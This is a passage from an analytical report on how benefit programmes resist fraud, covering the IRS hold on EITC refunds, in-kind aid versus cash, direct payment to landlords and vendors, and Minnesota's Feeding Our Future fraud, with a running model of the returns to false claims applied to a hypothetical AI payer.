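The IRS also left much of the data it did have unused. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined 8.4 million electronic returns that claimed the credits and reported only wages. TIGTA's *Employer Noncompliance With Wage Reporting Requirements Significantly Reduces the Ability to Verify* (2018) found that 1.5 million of them had wages that did not match a W-2 or had no W-2. The IRS reviewed 4.7% of these and paid the other 1.4 million, worth $8.2 billion, without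 a review, citing limited resources.

Most of that $8.2 billion may not have been fraud. By 20 April, late W-2s had resolved the discrepancy for 40% of the 1.4 million returns, and some of the rest could have been employers' mistakes. A W-2 supporting the claim later arrived for almost half of the 660,000 returns that had none when the hold ended. The IRS also told GAO in 2019 that it had found no significant link between late W-2s and fraud.

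Wage reports also miss most of the errors in these credits. The IRS estimated that it improperly paid $16.8 billion of EITC in 2016, including both honest mistakes and fraud. According to TIGTA, only about 6% of that came from misreported income. Many other errors concern whether a child is related to the claimant and lives with them, which employers don't report.

In 2019 the IRS delayed 10.7 million refunds worth almost $58 billion. By 23 February it had identified 3,529 fraudulent claims for the credits and stopped $12.2 million in refunds, or 0.02% of the delayed money, according to inspector general figures cited by Kondratjeva and colleagues. That count is from early in the filing season and may have risen later.

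None of these figures count fraudsters who stopped filing because of the hold. Reports from victims of refund identity theft fell by about 40% in the first nine months of 2017, but the IRS attributed the drop to better fraud filters.

The earlier data also helped some honest taxpayers. In 2017 the IRS used it to remove about 321,000 electronic returns from the more than 700,000 that its fraud filters had selected for review.

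### Longer waits for riskier claims

The IRS estimated that it could have saved $533 million in 2017 by holding the same refunds until 1 March, about eight times what it saved with the February date. Holding every taxpayer's refund until 1 March would have saved $895 million. GAO criticised the analysis for not fully assessing the cost to taxpayers.

The IRS instead lengthened the wait only for some people. Since 2019, when a higher-risk return claims the credits, the IRS has held it past 15 February until a W-2 arrives. In 2020 it extended this to other high-risk returns. Since 2022, employers have had to file electronically if they submit ten or more forms a year, down from 250, so more data arrives in time.

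Some records still arrive late. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026) reports that payers of pensions and gambling winnings have until 31 March to report them. In the 2024 season, the IRS had no matching form for 75% of the 20 million returns with pension income when they were filed. It estimates that earlier deadlines for certain forms could save $944 million over ten years.

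The IRS also now suspends suspicious returns for longer so that it can consider more third-party forms before deciding how to treat them, according to TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026). By the end of February 2026, the IRS had identified about 33,000 fraudulent returns, compared with 58,000 a year earlier. IRS managers attributed the fall to this change.

### What the wait did to families

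In 2017, more than $40 billion in refunds arrived about two weeks later than usual. *High-frequency Spending Responses to the Earned Income Tax Credit* (Aladangady, Aron-Dine and colleagues, 2018) used daily card and electronic payments to measure how the delay affected spending. It compared 2017 with the previous three years, and states where many people claim the EITC with states where fewer do.

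Recipients spent about 15 cents of each refund dollar at shops and restaurants within two weeks of the payment. That is about $670 per household, based on the average refund of $4,479 that claimants who filed before mid-February had received in earlier years. Spending did not rise before the money arrived, which suggests that many families had neither savings nor credit to cover the wait. Some of the delayed spending was on groceries, which are harder to put off than a new television. By contrast, workers not eligible for the EITC did not change their spending in 2017, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delaying Tax Refunds Constrains Spending On Daily Living Expenses*.

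The number of refund anticipation loans, which borrowers repay when their refunds arrive, rose from 470,000 in 2016 to 1.7 million in 2017. The hold may have caused some of this increase, but tax preparation companies may also have marketed the loans more heavily.

Kondratjeva and colleagues looked for hardship directly by surveying 5,339 EITC recipients who had used free tax software in 2016 or 2017 about the six months after they filed. They compared people who filed before 15 February, whom the hold affected in 2017, with people who filed later. From 2016 to 2017, food insecurity rose by 6.9 percentage points among early filers relative to later filers. Among people who filed before 1 February, and so waited longest, the relative increase was 9.6 points.

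The study found no significant effect on missed rent or mortgage payments, late bills, skipped medical care, skipped prescriptions or unsecured debt. The result for food is less certain than it may seem. The gap appeared because food insecurity fell by about six points among later filers, while it hardly changed among early filers. Only 5.7% of the people invited in 2017 answered the first survey, and about a third of those answered the second. The evidence that families postponed spending is stronger than the evidence that the delay caused lasting hardship.

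Families did not avoid the wait by planning for it. In a 2016 survey of early claimants, 91% had not heard that the hold was coming. Claimants also filed at about the same time in 2018 as they had before the hold.

### What a wait does to the +$14 return

Suppose an AI payer holds each $100 payment for two weeks and receives no new information in that time. At 10% annual interest, the delay costs a successful fraudster about 38 cents. Since only one false claim in five succeeds, the expected return on a false claim falls by about 8 cents, from $14 to $13.92.

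To lower the chance of payment below the 6% break-even point, the payer would have to use the wait to stop more than 70% of the false claims it would otherwise have paid.

| False claims stopped during the wait, of those otherwise paid | Chance of payment | Return to a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | about +$14 |
| 4.7% | 19% | about +$13 |
| 36% | 13% | about +$7 |
| 70% | 6% | about $0 |

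The two middle rows use rates from the 2017 hold. The IRS reviewed 4.7% of the returns with wage discrepancies in TIGTA's analysis. By 14 February, it had matched wage data for about 36% of all held returns. If false claims were as easy to match as other claims, a payer that had the same data and acted on every mismatch could stop at most about 36% of the false ones.

A delay therefore relies more on detection than the other payout defences do. A $25 cap reduces what a fraudster can collect even if the payer never learns anything about the claim, whereas a delay helps only if useful information arrives and the payer acts on it. But that information can come from someone other than the claimant, such as an employer, which makes it harder to forge than a photograph the claimant sends.

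The payer also has to decide what to do when no information arrives. If it pays, a fraudster can invent a job at a small firm that reports late, or a hardship that nobody reports. If it keeps waiting, it also delays payment to honest people with slow employers. The 2017 figures suggest that this group would be large, since W-2s that arrived after the hold ended supported almost half of the returns that had none at that point.

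An AI payer would rarely have a record as useful as a W-2. During the wait, evidence might arrive that a flood missed the claimant's street, or a person might report that someone else had used their name. The payer could also compare claims that arrived in the same two weeks and find 40 copies of one hospital bill. If a record already exists, software can check it immediately and the claimant doesn't need to wait.

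The payer could also release each payment as soon as a record supports it. The IRS can't do this before 15 February, so in 2017 even people whose wages it had already verified had to wait. Software could release payments one at a time at almost no cost.

### Who bears the wait

A fraudster who files 50 false claims a day receives nothing for the first two weeks, but then payments arrive every day, as they would without the delay. Someone with one urgent need can't spread out the wait this way. If the delay causes a tenant to pay a $30 late fee, that is almost 80 times the 38 cents it costs a successful fraudster.

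People with the least savings are the most likely to claim early. In Kondratjeva and colleagues' sample for 2016, the median early filer had $400 in cash and similar assets, compared with $1,075 for later filers. In the 2016 survey of early claimants, 31% expected a one-week delay to hurt their finances at least somewhat, and more than half expected a delay of three or four weeks to do so. The Tax Policy Center's *Cash-Constrained Families Will Have To Wait For EITC and Child Credit Refunds* notes that the IRS doesn't hold refunds for any other large group of taxpayers.

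Honest people selected by the fraud filters can wait much longer. About half of the returns the IRS's identity-theft filters select are legitimate, which came to 2.4 million in 2024. After these taxpayers prove who they are, the IRS takes another 13 days on average to process the return, according to TIGTA. In the 2026 season, more than 1 million taxpayers waited an average of five and a half weeks for their refunds, The Center Square reports.

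Victims of identity theft have some reason to prefer a hold, because if a thief's return gets through, the IRS takes about 18 months to resolve the victim's case.

### Paying part at once

The IRS holds the whole refund, including any part unrelated to the credits, according to its *When to Expect Your Refund if You Claimed the Earned Income Tax*. Among the early filers in the hardship study, the EITC made up just over half of the average refund. Paying the rest immediately would have given families a large sum in early February. But much of the rest is usually tax that an employer withheld from wages, which a fraudster can also make up.

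An AI payer could send a small advance and hold the remainder. The recipient would get the second payment without having to complete a task, unlike with the instalments that colleges use. An advance of 15% would match what EITC recipients typically spend at shops and restaurants in the first two weeks, but it would not cover the rent.

The drawback is that the payer can't use what it learns later to protect the advance. If one false claim in five still gets the advance, the payer has to stop more of the second payments to reduce the fraudster's return to zero.

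| Paid at once | Held for two weeks | Second payments to false claims that the payer must stop |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | 70% |
| $10 | $90 | 78% |
| $15 | $85 | 82% |
| $20 | $80 | 88% |
| $30 | $70 | 100% |

These figures use the earlier $6 cost of a false claim. If cheaper identities cut that cost to $2, a fraudster earns an average of $1 per claim from a $15 advance, even if the payer stops all second payments. The advance would then have to stay below $10 to make false claims unprofitable.

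## Medicaid home care and Indonesian food aid: goods and services in place of cash

A fraudster who gets past a delay still collects the whole payment in cash. In-kind aid reduces what the payment is worth to someone who does not need it. The standard argument for it is in Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). They argue that goods can be the better choice when a payer cannot tell people in need from impostors, though they accept the reason economists usually favour cash, which is that no recipient prefers goods to the money they cost.

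In one of their examples, a programme gives $5,000 a year to people who report an income of $1,000. Genuine recipients then have $6,000 and spend $2,000 of it on low-quality housing. Impostors, who hide another $9,000 of income, spend $4,000 on better housing. If the programme instead gives $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of the low-quality housing, genuine recipients lose nothing, because they would have rented it anyway. Impostors get housing they don't want and value at less than $2,000.

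Nichols and Zeckhauser would go further and offer slightly worse housing than genuine recipients would choose. This hurts those recipients a little and impostors much more, so the payer can offer a larger benefit before cheating becomes attractive. In their numerical example of a similar restriction, a limit on recipients' earnings lets the transfer rise from 1.25 to 1.575 units, and the genuine recipient ends up better off despite the limit.

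The argument holds only if the payer prevents resale and people in need want the good more than impostors with the same apparent income do. Programmes that hand out better goods than recipients would buy for themselves waste recipients' money and attract impostors instead of deterring them.

### Home care or a budget

The best evidence on the drawbacks of such a restriction comes from a human-run programme. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for carers who help people at home with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. From 1998, Medicaid programmes in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey ran randomised trials called Cash and Counseling. Half of the participants got the usual benefit, free care from an approved agency. The other half got a budget of roughly the same value to spend on care-related goods and services. The budget worked almost like cash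 because participants could use it to pay relatives and friends, and 86% of recipients did.

Lieber and Lockwood (2018), in *Targeting with In-kind Transfers*, analysed the 2,470 participants aged 65 or over. Those offered free agency care used an average of 14 hours of professional care a week, compared with seven for those offered the budget. They estimate that each extra dollar in the hourly price reduces use by 1.8 hours a week, so someone who takes 14 free hours would buy none at about $8 an hour. If the value of an hour falls steadily from that price for the first hour to nothing for the last, the 14 hours are worth about $54 to that person. Medicaid pays $192 for those hours, so the recipient values the care at 28% of its cost.

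Few eligible people used the benefit. Estimates of take-up in 1999 range from 5% to 19%, depending on how one counts the people who qualified. Users were in worse health than eligible non-users. Among users, 66% had difficulty with at least four basic daily activities, compared with 46% of non-users. Users were also more likely to live alone (39% against 29%), although that difference could be due to chance. Some people may have stayed away because they had not heard of the programme or found it a hassle, so the form of the aid may explain only part of this pattern.

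The trials separate the effect of the form of aid from those other causes. In Arkansas, the only state with the necessary data, the average benefit was $133 a week. Among people offered free care, the heaviest 5% of users received $843 a week. Budgets were about the same for heavy and light users, even though each was based on an individual medical examination. Letting people decide how much care to accept was better than the examination at directing help to those who wanted a lot of it.

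The same mechanism should deter healthy people from faking need, since they gain nothing from a stranger's help with bathing. The trials did not measure fraud, however, because the participants had already qualified for care.

### Why care could still beat cash

Lieber and Lockwood find that providing mostly in-kind care is better than giving cash, even though recipients value the care so little, because it provides better insurance. People can't know in advance whether they will need a few hours of help a week or round-the-clock care, which costs about $131,000 a year at the average price. An equal payment to everyone would be far too small for those who need round-the-clock care and more than enough for those who need a few hours a week. Free care wastes a lot of money on hours that people hardly value, but it gives the most help to those with the greatest need.

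In the model, the best policy covers 87% of the cost of care and pays the rest of the budget in cash. Under a cash-only programme of the same cost, a person with an income of $15,000 would need another $6,416 a year to be equally well off. This figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

| Change to the model | Yearly gain over cash |
|---|---|
| None | $6,416 |
| Use of care responds almost three times as strongly to its price | $5,086 |
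| Everyone's demand for care is half as large | $2,554 |
| Nobody wants more than 50 hours a week | $1,683 |
| Money is worth less to people who need more care | $1,505 |
| An extra dollar matters less to people who have little | $133 |

The last row matters most. The main version assumes that halving what a person has to live on makes an extra dollar eight times as valuable to them. If halving it makes the dollar only twice as valuable, almost all the gain disappears. The model also treats differences in people's use of care as bad luck, although some are predictable or result from people's own choices. It assumes everyone takes up the benefit automatically, and it leaves out administrative costs.

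People in the trials who received the budget were more satisfied with their care and their lives, and their health was as good or better. Many states have since made their home care benefits more flexible, a trend that Lieber and Lockwood question.

Their result applies best to an AI payer that covers an open-ended need, such as care after an operation. In the trials, nothing seems to have limited how much free care a person could use, so the benefit grew with the need. The benefit of a fixed $100 package can't grow that way, so the package can only deter people who don't want it.

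### From rice to vouchers in Indonesia

Indonesia's government moved in the opposite direction, from goods towards money. It replaced the rice it had been giving poor households with electronic vouchers of about the same value, which people could spend on rice and eggs at private shops. The government chose at random which of 105 districts would switch first. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2023) found in *Electronic Food Vouchers* that the households the programme was meant for received 46% more assistance in the voucher districts. Among the poorest 15% of households, poverty fell by 20%. Recipients also got better rice and ate more eggs.

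The two benefits were nearly identical on paper, so the difference came from how the aid reached people. Anyone who handles a sack of rice on its way to a village can divide it among more families or swap it for a cheaper grade, which is harder to do with a balance on a card in one person's name.

*Food vs. Food Stamps* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that overall leakage stayed the same, while the cost of running the programme fell substantially. The extra aid for targeted households therefore seems to have come largely from other households that used to get some of the rice, rather than from less theft. Benjamin Olken, one of the economists behind the study, acknowledged in MIT News (2023) that these people lost out, and asked whether better targeting could ensure that all of the neediest got something. If the official list had missed some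 poor families, informal sharing of the rice may have helped correct the mistake.

This was a human-run programme, and the experiment compared two ways of delivering aid to listed households, so it does not show whether rice or vouchers attract more false claims. The vouchers could be spent only on rice and eggs, so they were still more restrictive than cash. The risk of losses in the supply chain also applies to AI-run aid. An AI payer that orders groceries from a supermarket for delivery to the claimant's door relies on fewer people than a national rice programme, but one that sends goods through local distributors could lose much of their value on the way. Vouchers depend on local shops, which is a weakness in remote villages, where rice prices rose modestly after the switch.

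### What the goods would fetch

With the $6 cost of a false claim and the 0.2 chance of payment used earlier, the return on a claim for $100 worth of goods is

R = 0.2 × v × $100 − $6 = $20v − $6

If goods are worth 25 cents on the dollar to someone who doesn't need them, a fraudulent claim that would return $14 in cash loses $1 instead. The fraudster breaks even when this value, v, is 30 cents on the dollar. v is either what the fraudster gains by using the goods or what they sell for minus the cost of selling them, whichever is higher. If a $100 item sells for $40 but takes $10 of time and postage to sell, and using it would be worth less than $30 to the fraudster, v is 0.30.

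Most ordinary goods resell for much more than that. Whitmore (2002), in *What Are Food Stamps Worth?*, found that US food stamps, which recipients could spend only on food, traded illegally at about 65% of their face value. Under SNAP, the programme that succeeded food stamps, the most common form of illegal trade is recipients selling their benefits to food retailers for cash at a discount, according to USDA's *Extent of SNAP Trafficking* (2021). In a refugee settlement in Kenya, Siu, Sterck and Rodgers (2021), in *The Freedom to Choose*, found that food bought with aid resold for 18% to 38% less than the shop price. Gift cards hold their value about as well, with a usual resale discount of 18% to 28% according to RetailWire's *Options abound for consumers with unwanted gift cards* (2016).

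| What the payer sends, at a cost of $100 | Value per dollar to someone without the need | Return to a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1.00 | +$14 |
| Gift card | $0.72 to $0.82 | about +$8 to +$10 |
| Food, at the Kenyan resale prices | $0.62 to $0.82 | about +$6 to +$10 |
| US food stamps | $0.65 | +$7 |
| Goods that resell badly | $0.25 | −$1 |
| A service that only the claimant can use | $0 | −$6 |

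Gift cards are a poor choice for an AI payer because a fraudster can receive them by email and sell them from anywhere. A new phone is only a little better, since any buyer can use it. A service or product fitted to one person is much harder to sell, because other people have little use for a carer's visit to someone else's home, glasses made to another person's prescription or the repair of a boiler they don't own.

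In the model that Siu and colleagues use, the resale price also falls when many households sell food and few people nearby have money to buy it. Only 5.9% of adults in their sample worked for an income. A fraudster selling a few food parcels in a large city could probably get a better price.

In-kind aid does little to stop people who lie about their circumstances but would use the goods. A family that hides income to get $100 of groceries can spend $100 less at the supermarket, so v is 1. Whitmore estimates that only 20% to 30% of food stamp recipients would spend less on food than the value of their stamps if they got cash instead, so for the rest the stamps were as good as cash.

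The test is harder to pass when false claims are cheaper to make. If the cost of a claim falls from $6 to $2, the break-even value drops to 10 cents on the dollar, and almost anything with a resale market fails the test.

A fraudster gains as much from a cash payment capped at $25 as from goods that resell for $25. But if those goods cost the payer $100, each successful false claim loses the payer $100 instead of $25. In-kind aid saves money only if fraudsters notice that applying is unprofitable and stop. An operator whose software sends the same story to every payer it can find may not notice for some time.

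### What genuine recipients lose

The resale discount that lowers a fraudster's profit also costs genuine recipients money when they sell aid to buy something else they need. Refugees in the Kalobeyei settlement, where Siu and colleagues did their study, each received about $14 a month from the World Food Programme, and until June 2019 they could spend it only on food. Almost none had other income, so many sold some of the food to buy other things. At the prices in the study, a family that sold $10 of food to buy soap got between $6.20 and $8.20.

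In June 2019 the programme lifted the restriction for 1,050 households in one part of the settlement. Where a family lived depended mostly on when it had arrived, so Siu and colleagues could compare similar households on either side of the boundary. Five months later, families whose money was still restricted spent less on alcohol, tobacco and eating out. But they did not eat significantly better, and they were less satisfied with their lives. Most households were in debt, and creditors often held their SIM or bank cards as a guarantee. Lifting the restriction helped less when a family depended on one shopkeeper for credit.

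Recipients lose less when the goods are close to what they would have bought. Whitmore estimates that food stamp recipients who would rather have spent less on food valued their benefits at 80% of face value. If an AI payer could find a $100 package worth $80 to genuine recipients and $25 to fraudsters, it would make fraud unprofitable and cost each genuine recipient $20. Capping payments at $25 would cost each of them $75.

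Home care looks worse on this measure. Lieber and Lockwood estimate that $100 of care is worth $28 to an average user, which is barely more than the capped payment, yet the care costs the payer four times as much. It is worth far more to someone with severe needs and no family nearby, so a payer has to decide how much weight to give those people relative to other users.

Adding a small amount of cash can reduce the loss. If the in-kind part is a service that fraudsters can't sell, the payer can combine $70 of it with up to $30 in cash without making false claims profitable. With goods that resell at 25 cents on the dollar, the payer can add only about $7 in cash.

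Fixed rules about benefits can also work badly in individual cases. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a girl with viral encephalitis whom Medicaid would cover only in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and hospital care cost substantially more. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser supported the exception but thought the rule might still make sense on average, because seriously ill people usually want to be in hospital. An AI payer could review exception requests at almost no cost, but each exception gives false claimants something new to ask for.

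Stigma may also keep people away. Lieber and Lockwood list it among the possible reasons many eligible Americans don't claim food stamps. An AI payer could avoid some of that stigma by using supermarket deliveries, which look the same whoever paid for them. However, a $10 courier fee takes a tenth of a $100 package.

### What a software agent can send

A software agent with a payment card can order standard goods such as groceries, nappies, bedding or school books from any online shop that delivers to the claimant. AI shopkeepers like Claudius have already bought goods and given them away. An aid agent could choose items with little resale value, such as cooked meals or children's clothes in a particular size. It could also follow Nichols and Zeckhauser and buy a basic phone instead of a popular model.

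An AI payer can also book some services, if the business takes bookings online. A plumber or a taxi to a clinic would suit many emergencies, and a plumber who finds no leak can tell the payer. This protection fails if a dishonest supplier invents the recipient, as happened in Minnesota's meal programme.

Other kinds of help need people the agent can't replace. Medicaid home care starts with a medical examination and requires an agency with trained staff. Prescription medicine needs a prescriber, and a flat needs a landlord who accepts the tenant. The agent can pay for these and handle messages, but it can't wash a patient or check in person that the carer arrived.

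Delivery also requires an address and a courier who serves it. A software agent would struggle to deliver parcels to individual shelters in a settlement like Kalobeyei, but it could send residents a balance that local shops accept, as the World Food Programme does.

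## Rent relief and Minnesota's meal programme: paying the vendor directly

Giving goods deters people who have no use for them, but the payer has to choose and deliver the goods. With vendor payment, the claimant names their own landlord, clinic or shop, and the payer sends the money there. Two human-run programmes in the United States show the main weaknesses of vendor payment. In pandemic rent relief, some landlords refused the money, which could leave eligible tenants without help. In Minnesota's child meal programme, vendors claimed money for children they had made up.

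### From application to landlord

Emergency Rental Assistance (ERA) provided nearly $46.55 billion for rent and utility bills during the pandemic, according to GAO's *Emergency Rental Assistance* (2022). The Treasury gave the money to state, local, territorial and tribal governments, which ran their own programmes from early 2021. A tenant's household income could not exceed 80% of the local median. Tenants typically applied with evidence of their income, hardship linked to COVID-19 and the rent they owed. The programme then asked the landlord to take part and, if the landlord agreed, paid them directly.

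One landlord could account for many claims. The U.S. Digital Service, a federal technology unit, reported that about two-thirds of applicants in Massachusetts lived in subsidised housing and that the state set up batch payments to larger landlords.

An honest landlord can confirm that the tenancy and the debt are real, so an applicant can't invent either. But the landlord may not know what the tenant earns, and a tenant who hid a high income still gained the full value of the payment.

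The money moved slowly at first. GAO found that about a quarter of the governments had paid nobody five months into the programme, and that governments overall had used less than half of the funds after nine months. The causes included too few staff, poor technology, unclear guidance and the work of collecting proof that tenants were eligible.

### Landlords who refused

The money often came with conditions. Landlords disliked having to freeze the rent, forgive arrears or suspend evictions, according to a research summary from The Habitat Group, a publisher for apartment managers. In a survey by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, 70% of landlords with tenants in arrears said that receiving all the back rent would change their mind about an eviction. Only 45% of those who were very dissatisfied with their relationship with the tenant would have kept the tenant. These landlords were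 also less likely to apply for the aid, since taking it limited their power to evict. Paying landlords directly therefore worked worst for some of the tenants most at risk of losing their homes.

The Treasury responded by letting programmes pay tenants. *Guidance on Direct-to-Tenant Emergency Rental Assistance*, from the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), which campaigns for affordable housing, explains the rules for the first round of funding. Programmes were supposed to pay the tenant if the landlord refused or did not respond, and a single written request could be enough of an attempt to reach the landlord. Cohen's *Evictions Are Life-Altering* describes Brewer, a 64-year-old Chicago tenant whose landlord was threatening to evict her and had no interest in the programme. The city gave her a cheque, and she paid off her entire rent debt.

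Many tenants in her position may not have known this was possible. In NLIHC's *ERASE Landlord Tenant Survey Summary*, 70% of the programmes surveyed said they would pay tenants whose landlords refused, but only 28% of programmes said so explicitly in their public materials.

The Treasury also made it easier to prove eligibility. Between February and August 2021, it encouraged programmes to accept self-attestation, a written statement by the tenant in place of documents such as pay stubs, according to GAO's *Additional Grantee Monitoring Needed to Manage Known Risks*. The Treasury wanted to speed up payments and acknowledged that self-attestation increased the risk of fraud.

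Programmes that made these changes spent faster. NLIHC (2021) found that those accepting self-attestation for both income and hardship spent 39% of their allocation over the summer of 2021, compared with 26% for those that accepted neither. Programmes that paid tenants when landlords did not cooperate had spent 33% of their money by the end of July, compared with 28% for the others. Eviction Lab (2026), a research group at Princeton University, also found that programmes allowing payment to tenants tended to move faster and reached a larger share of low-income renters in 2021. Programmes chose their own rules, so part of the difference may be due to how well they were run.

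### A fraud rate that nobody published

It is unclear how much fraud resulted from the faster payments. The Treasury lacked data on 26% of the payments made in 2021 and had not assessed whether households received duplicate payments, according to Nextgov's *Treasury lacks data on pandemic-era rental assistance payments, report says* (2022). In mid-2023, when programmes had spent about 87% of the money, GAO found that the payment data were still incomplete.

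In May 2024 the government judged ERA susceptible to significant improper payments, a category that includes honest errors as well as fraud. But *Departmental Offices*, a page on the government's payment accuracy website, shows no ERA results for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The Treasury inspector general's *Desk Review of Emergency Rental Assistance Payments* (2024) recommended that Houston and Harris County in Texas examine payments linked to 1,797 household addresses. This figure does not measure how many payments were fraudulent.

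Nobody can say how much fraud landlord payment prevented, or how much returned when programmes paid tenants, because there is no fraud rate for either method. The argument for paying tenants is based on the people it reached.

### Meals for invented children

The Minnesota fraud began further up the payment chain. The US Department of Agriculture funds meals for children from low-income families, and Minnesota's Department of Education paid that money to sponsors, organisations that recruited and supervised the sites where children collected food. Each site sent its sponsor a count of the meals served, lists of children and invoices for the food. The sponsor claimed the money from the state, kept part as an administrative fee and passed the rest to the site or its food supplier.

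Neither the children nor their parents had to claim anything. The vendor supplied all the evidence that the recipients existed, and the sponsor that was supposed to check it earned more when the vendor reported higher numbers.

During the pandemic, restaurants could join the programme and sites could hand out food away from schools. Feeding Our Future, a nonprofit sponsor, recruited many of the fraudulent sites. One was Salim Said's Minneapolis restaurant, which claimed to provide 6,000 meals a day. FBI cameras recorded about 40 people a day collecting food there, according to CBS News' *Key figure in Minnesota food fraud receives 30-year prison sentence*. In Willmar, a town of about 21,000 people, a small restaurant claimed to feed 3,000 children a day (FOX 9's *Feeding Our Future*).

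Abdiaziz Farah and his partners claimed 18 million meals at more than 30 sites and took more than $47 million. The paperwork was often careless. Some of the addresses were parking lots or empty shops, and the lists of children included "Serious Problem" and "Britishy Melony", FOX 9 reports. *Former deli operator sentenced for role in Feeding our Future fraud* (Longworth, 2026) describes a site that used a random formula to generate the children's ages.

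Such lists passed review partly because the people checking them took part in the fraud. Sites paid kickbacks to staff at Feeding Our Future and at another sponsor, Partners in Nutrition. Farah's restaurant also acted as a food supplier for other sites, so one participant's invoice could support another's meal count. The Department of Education received many complaints about Feeding Our Future but often told the sponsor to investigate itself, according to state auditors cited by CBS News.

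Farah's group received about $2.60 per meal. A limit on the payment for each child would have done little to reduce the fraudsters' gains, because they could add another child to the list at no cost.

Prosecutors put the total at roughly $250 million, and some reports say $300 million. By late August 2026 the courts had convicted 66 of the roughly 80 people charged. Aimee Bock, who founded Feeding Our Future, was sentenced in May 2026 to 41.5 years in prison and ordered to repay $243 million (FOX 9's *MN fraud*). Said received 30 years in October, bringing the number of people sentenced to 32 (Infobae's *Condenan a 30 años de prisión al “arquitecto” del fraude*, 2026). These penalties are far heavier than those most pandemic unemployment fraudsters faced, but they came years after the money was gone.

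### Autism and housing services

Minnesota's Medicaid programme pays private companies to treat autistic children. As in the meal programme, the companies report what they did and the state pays them. According to FOX 9's *Minnesota fraud fallout*, the state had 41 autism providers in 2018 and spent roughly $2.2 million on their services. By 2024 it had 439 and spent $228 million. Average spending per provider therefore rose from about $54,000 to $519,000. Some of the growth probably met real demand, but the state was investigating 85 of the providers around the start of 2026.

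Federal prosecutors had by then convicted Asha Farhan Hassan over a $14 million autism fraud. According to the charges, her company paid parents $300 to $1,500 a month for each child they enrolled. These children were real, unlike many on the meal lists, so the vendor had to share some of the money with their parents.

Housing Stabilization Services was a Medicaid programme that paid companies to help disabled and older people find and keep a home. The state closed it in 2025 over widespread fraud allegations. A federal jury has since convicted Sharmaine Meadows, who billed for help that clients had not received, according to Conservative Free Press' *Minnesota’s Medicaid Meltdown*.

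The total amount of fraud in Minnesota's services is disputed. Prosecutors have said it could reach $9 billion, while the Minnesota Star Tribune counted about $200 million in alleged fraud uncovered by early 2026 (Herscowitz and Lukitsch, *Minnesota released a report about social services fraud*). Yet a federal review found that Minnesota's Medicaid programme had an improper payment rate of 2.1%, well below the national average of 6.1% (CBS News, *Federal data shows Minnesota's Medicaid program has improper payment error rate*). A low error rate doesn't rule out this kind of fraud, because a vendor that invents a visit can also invent correct-looking paperwork for it.

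### Minnesota's new checks

In January 2026 Minnesota began reviewing claims in 14 high-risk services before paying them. Optum, a health data company, screens the claims. The state pays unflagged claims every two weeks and may ask for more documents on the rest, which can take up to 90 days, according to FOX 9's *Autism fraud in MN*.

Optum's first analysis covered almost four years of past claims and flagged 90% of the claims for autism services (FOX 9's *DHS Audit*). A filter that flags nearly everything is little help in deciding whom to pay. The state's Department of Human Services later said that many of the flagged claims turned out to be fine after Optum adjusted its analysis to fit the programme's rules (CBS News' *Minnesota watchdog urges stronger safeguards against Medicaid fraud*).

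Even a temporary hold on payments can endanger a vendor that needs them to pay its staff. Holland Autism Centers has 120 employees and a payroll of $250,000 every two weeks, so a 90-day wait would cover six paydays, or $1.5 million. It had to borrow money. The state also requires prior approval of each child's treatment plan, and a contractor is supposed to decide within five working days. In September 2026 one centre was still waiting for decisions on plans it had sent in June. Its owners had taken out personal loans and cashed in retirement savings to keep treating the children (CBS News' *Autism treatment plan approval backlog in Minnesota leaves families in limbo*).

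The largest check was a review of every vendor in 13 high-risk services. Federal officials had threatened to withhold up to $2 billion, and the state finished the review in five months. Owners had to disclose who controlled the business, give fingerprints and show licences and insurance, and inspectors then arrived unannounced. Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Minnesota completes review of nearly 5,600 high-risk Medicaid providers* (2026) gives the results:

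| Outcome of the review | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Passed | 2,061 |
| Removed for incomplete paperwork | 2,491 |
| Removed after a site visit | 916 |
| Removed after a background check | 4 |
| No longer offering a high-risk service | 111 |
| All vendors reviewed | 5,583 |

The state referred only 59 vendors, about 1%, to its inspector general. It removed some vendors for paperwork reasons even though they had sent their documents, because officials did not review the documents before the deadline, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Revalidation of 'High-Risk' Medicaid Providers* (2026).

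Options Inc., which has supported people with developmental disabilities since 1979, began its Medicaid revalidation review in May 2025, heard back in April 2026 and sent its last documents on 20 May. The state said this left too little time for a site visit and cut off the provider's funding (FOX 9's *Minnesota Medicaid revalidation*). Options passed the review weeks later, to the relief of the roughly 200 people it serves. Others fared worse, including a disabled adult who went without home care for a month and ended up in intensive care (Hoggard, 2026, *MN Medicaid providers in limbo after rapid revalidation process*).

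In mid-June the state let about 2,140 vendors bill again while it considered their appeals, but by 1 July it had dealt with fewer than 400 appeals. It could have avoided much of the harm by letting vendors with no sign of fraud keep billing from the start.

By December the checks had found more suspected fraud. In 2026 the state closed 736 major investigations in which it found a credible allegation of fraud and withheld payments, up from 153 the year before, and it made 3,780 site visits, up from 1,133 (CBS News' *Medicaid fraud case referrals jump to 736 this year* (2026)). These cases go to the attorney general's fraud unit and are not yet convictions. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026) reports that 78 of 330 claims failed a federal check and the federal government refused to cover $112.8 million. None of these figures measures how much fraud the new rules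 deterred.

### What collusion does to the −$6 return

In the running example, a false claim costs $6 and has a 0.2 chance of a $100 payout. If the money goes to an honest plumber for a leak that doesn't exist, the claimant gets nothing and loses $6 on average. But the claimant may find a plumber who will bill for work he hasn't done and share the payment. If the plumber hands over half, the claimant's average gain is 0.2 × $50 − $6 = $4, and the plumber's is $10.

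| Who cheats | What the cheat keeps of a $100 payout | Return to a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant alone, with an honest vendor | $0 | −$6 |
| Claimant, with a vendor who hands back $30 | $30 | $0 |
| Claimant, with a vendor who hands back half | $50 | +$4 |
| Vendor who invents the client | $100 | +$14 |
| Real tenant who hides income, with an honest landlord | $100 | +$19 |

Half is a plausible share, given that people who sold food stamps illegally got about 65% of face value. A vendor can offer less, because the claimant profits from any amount above $30.

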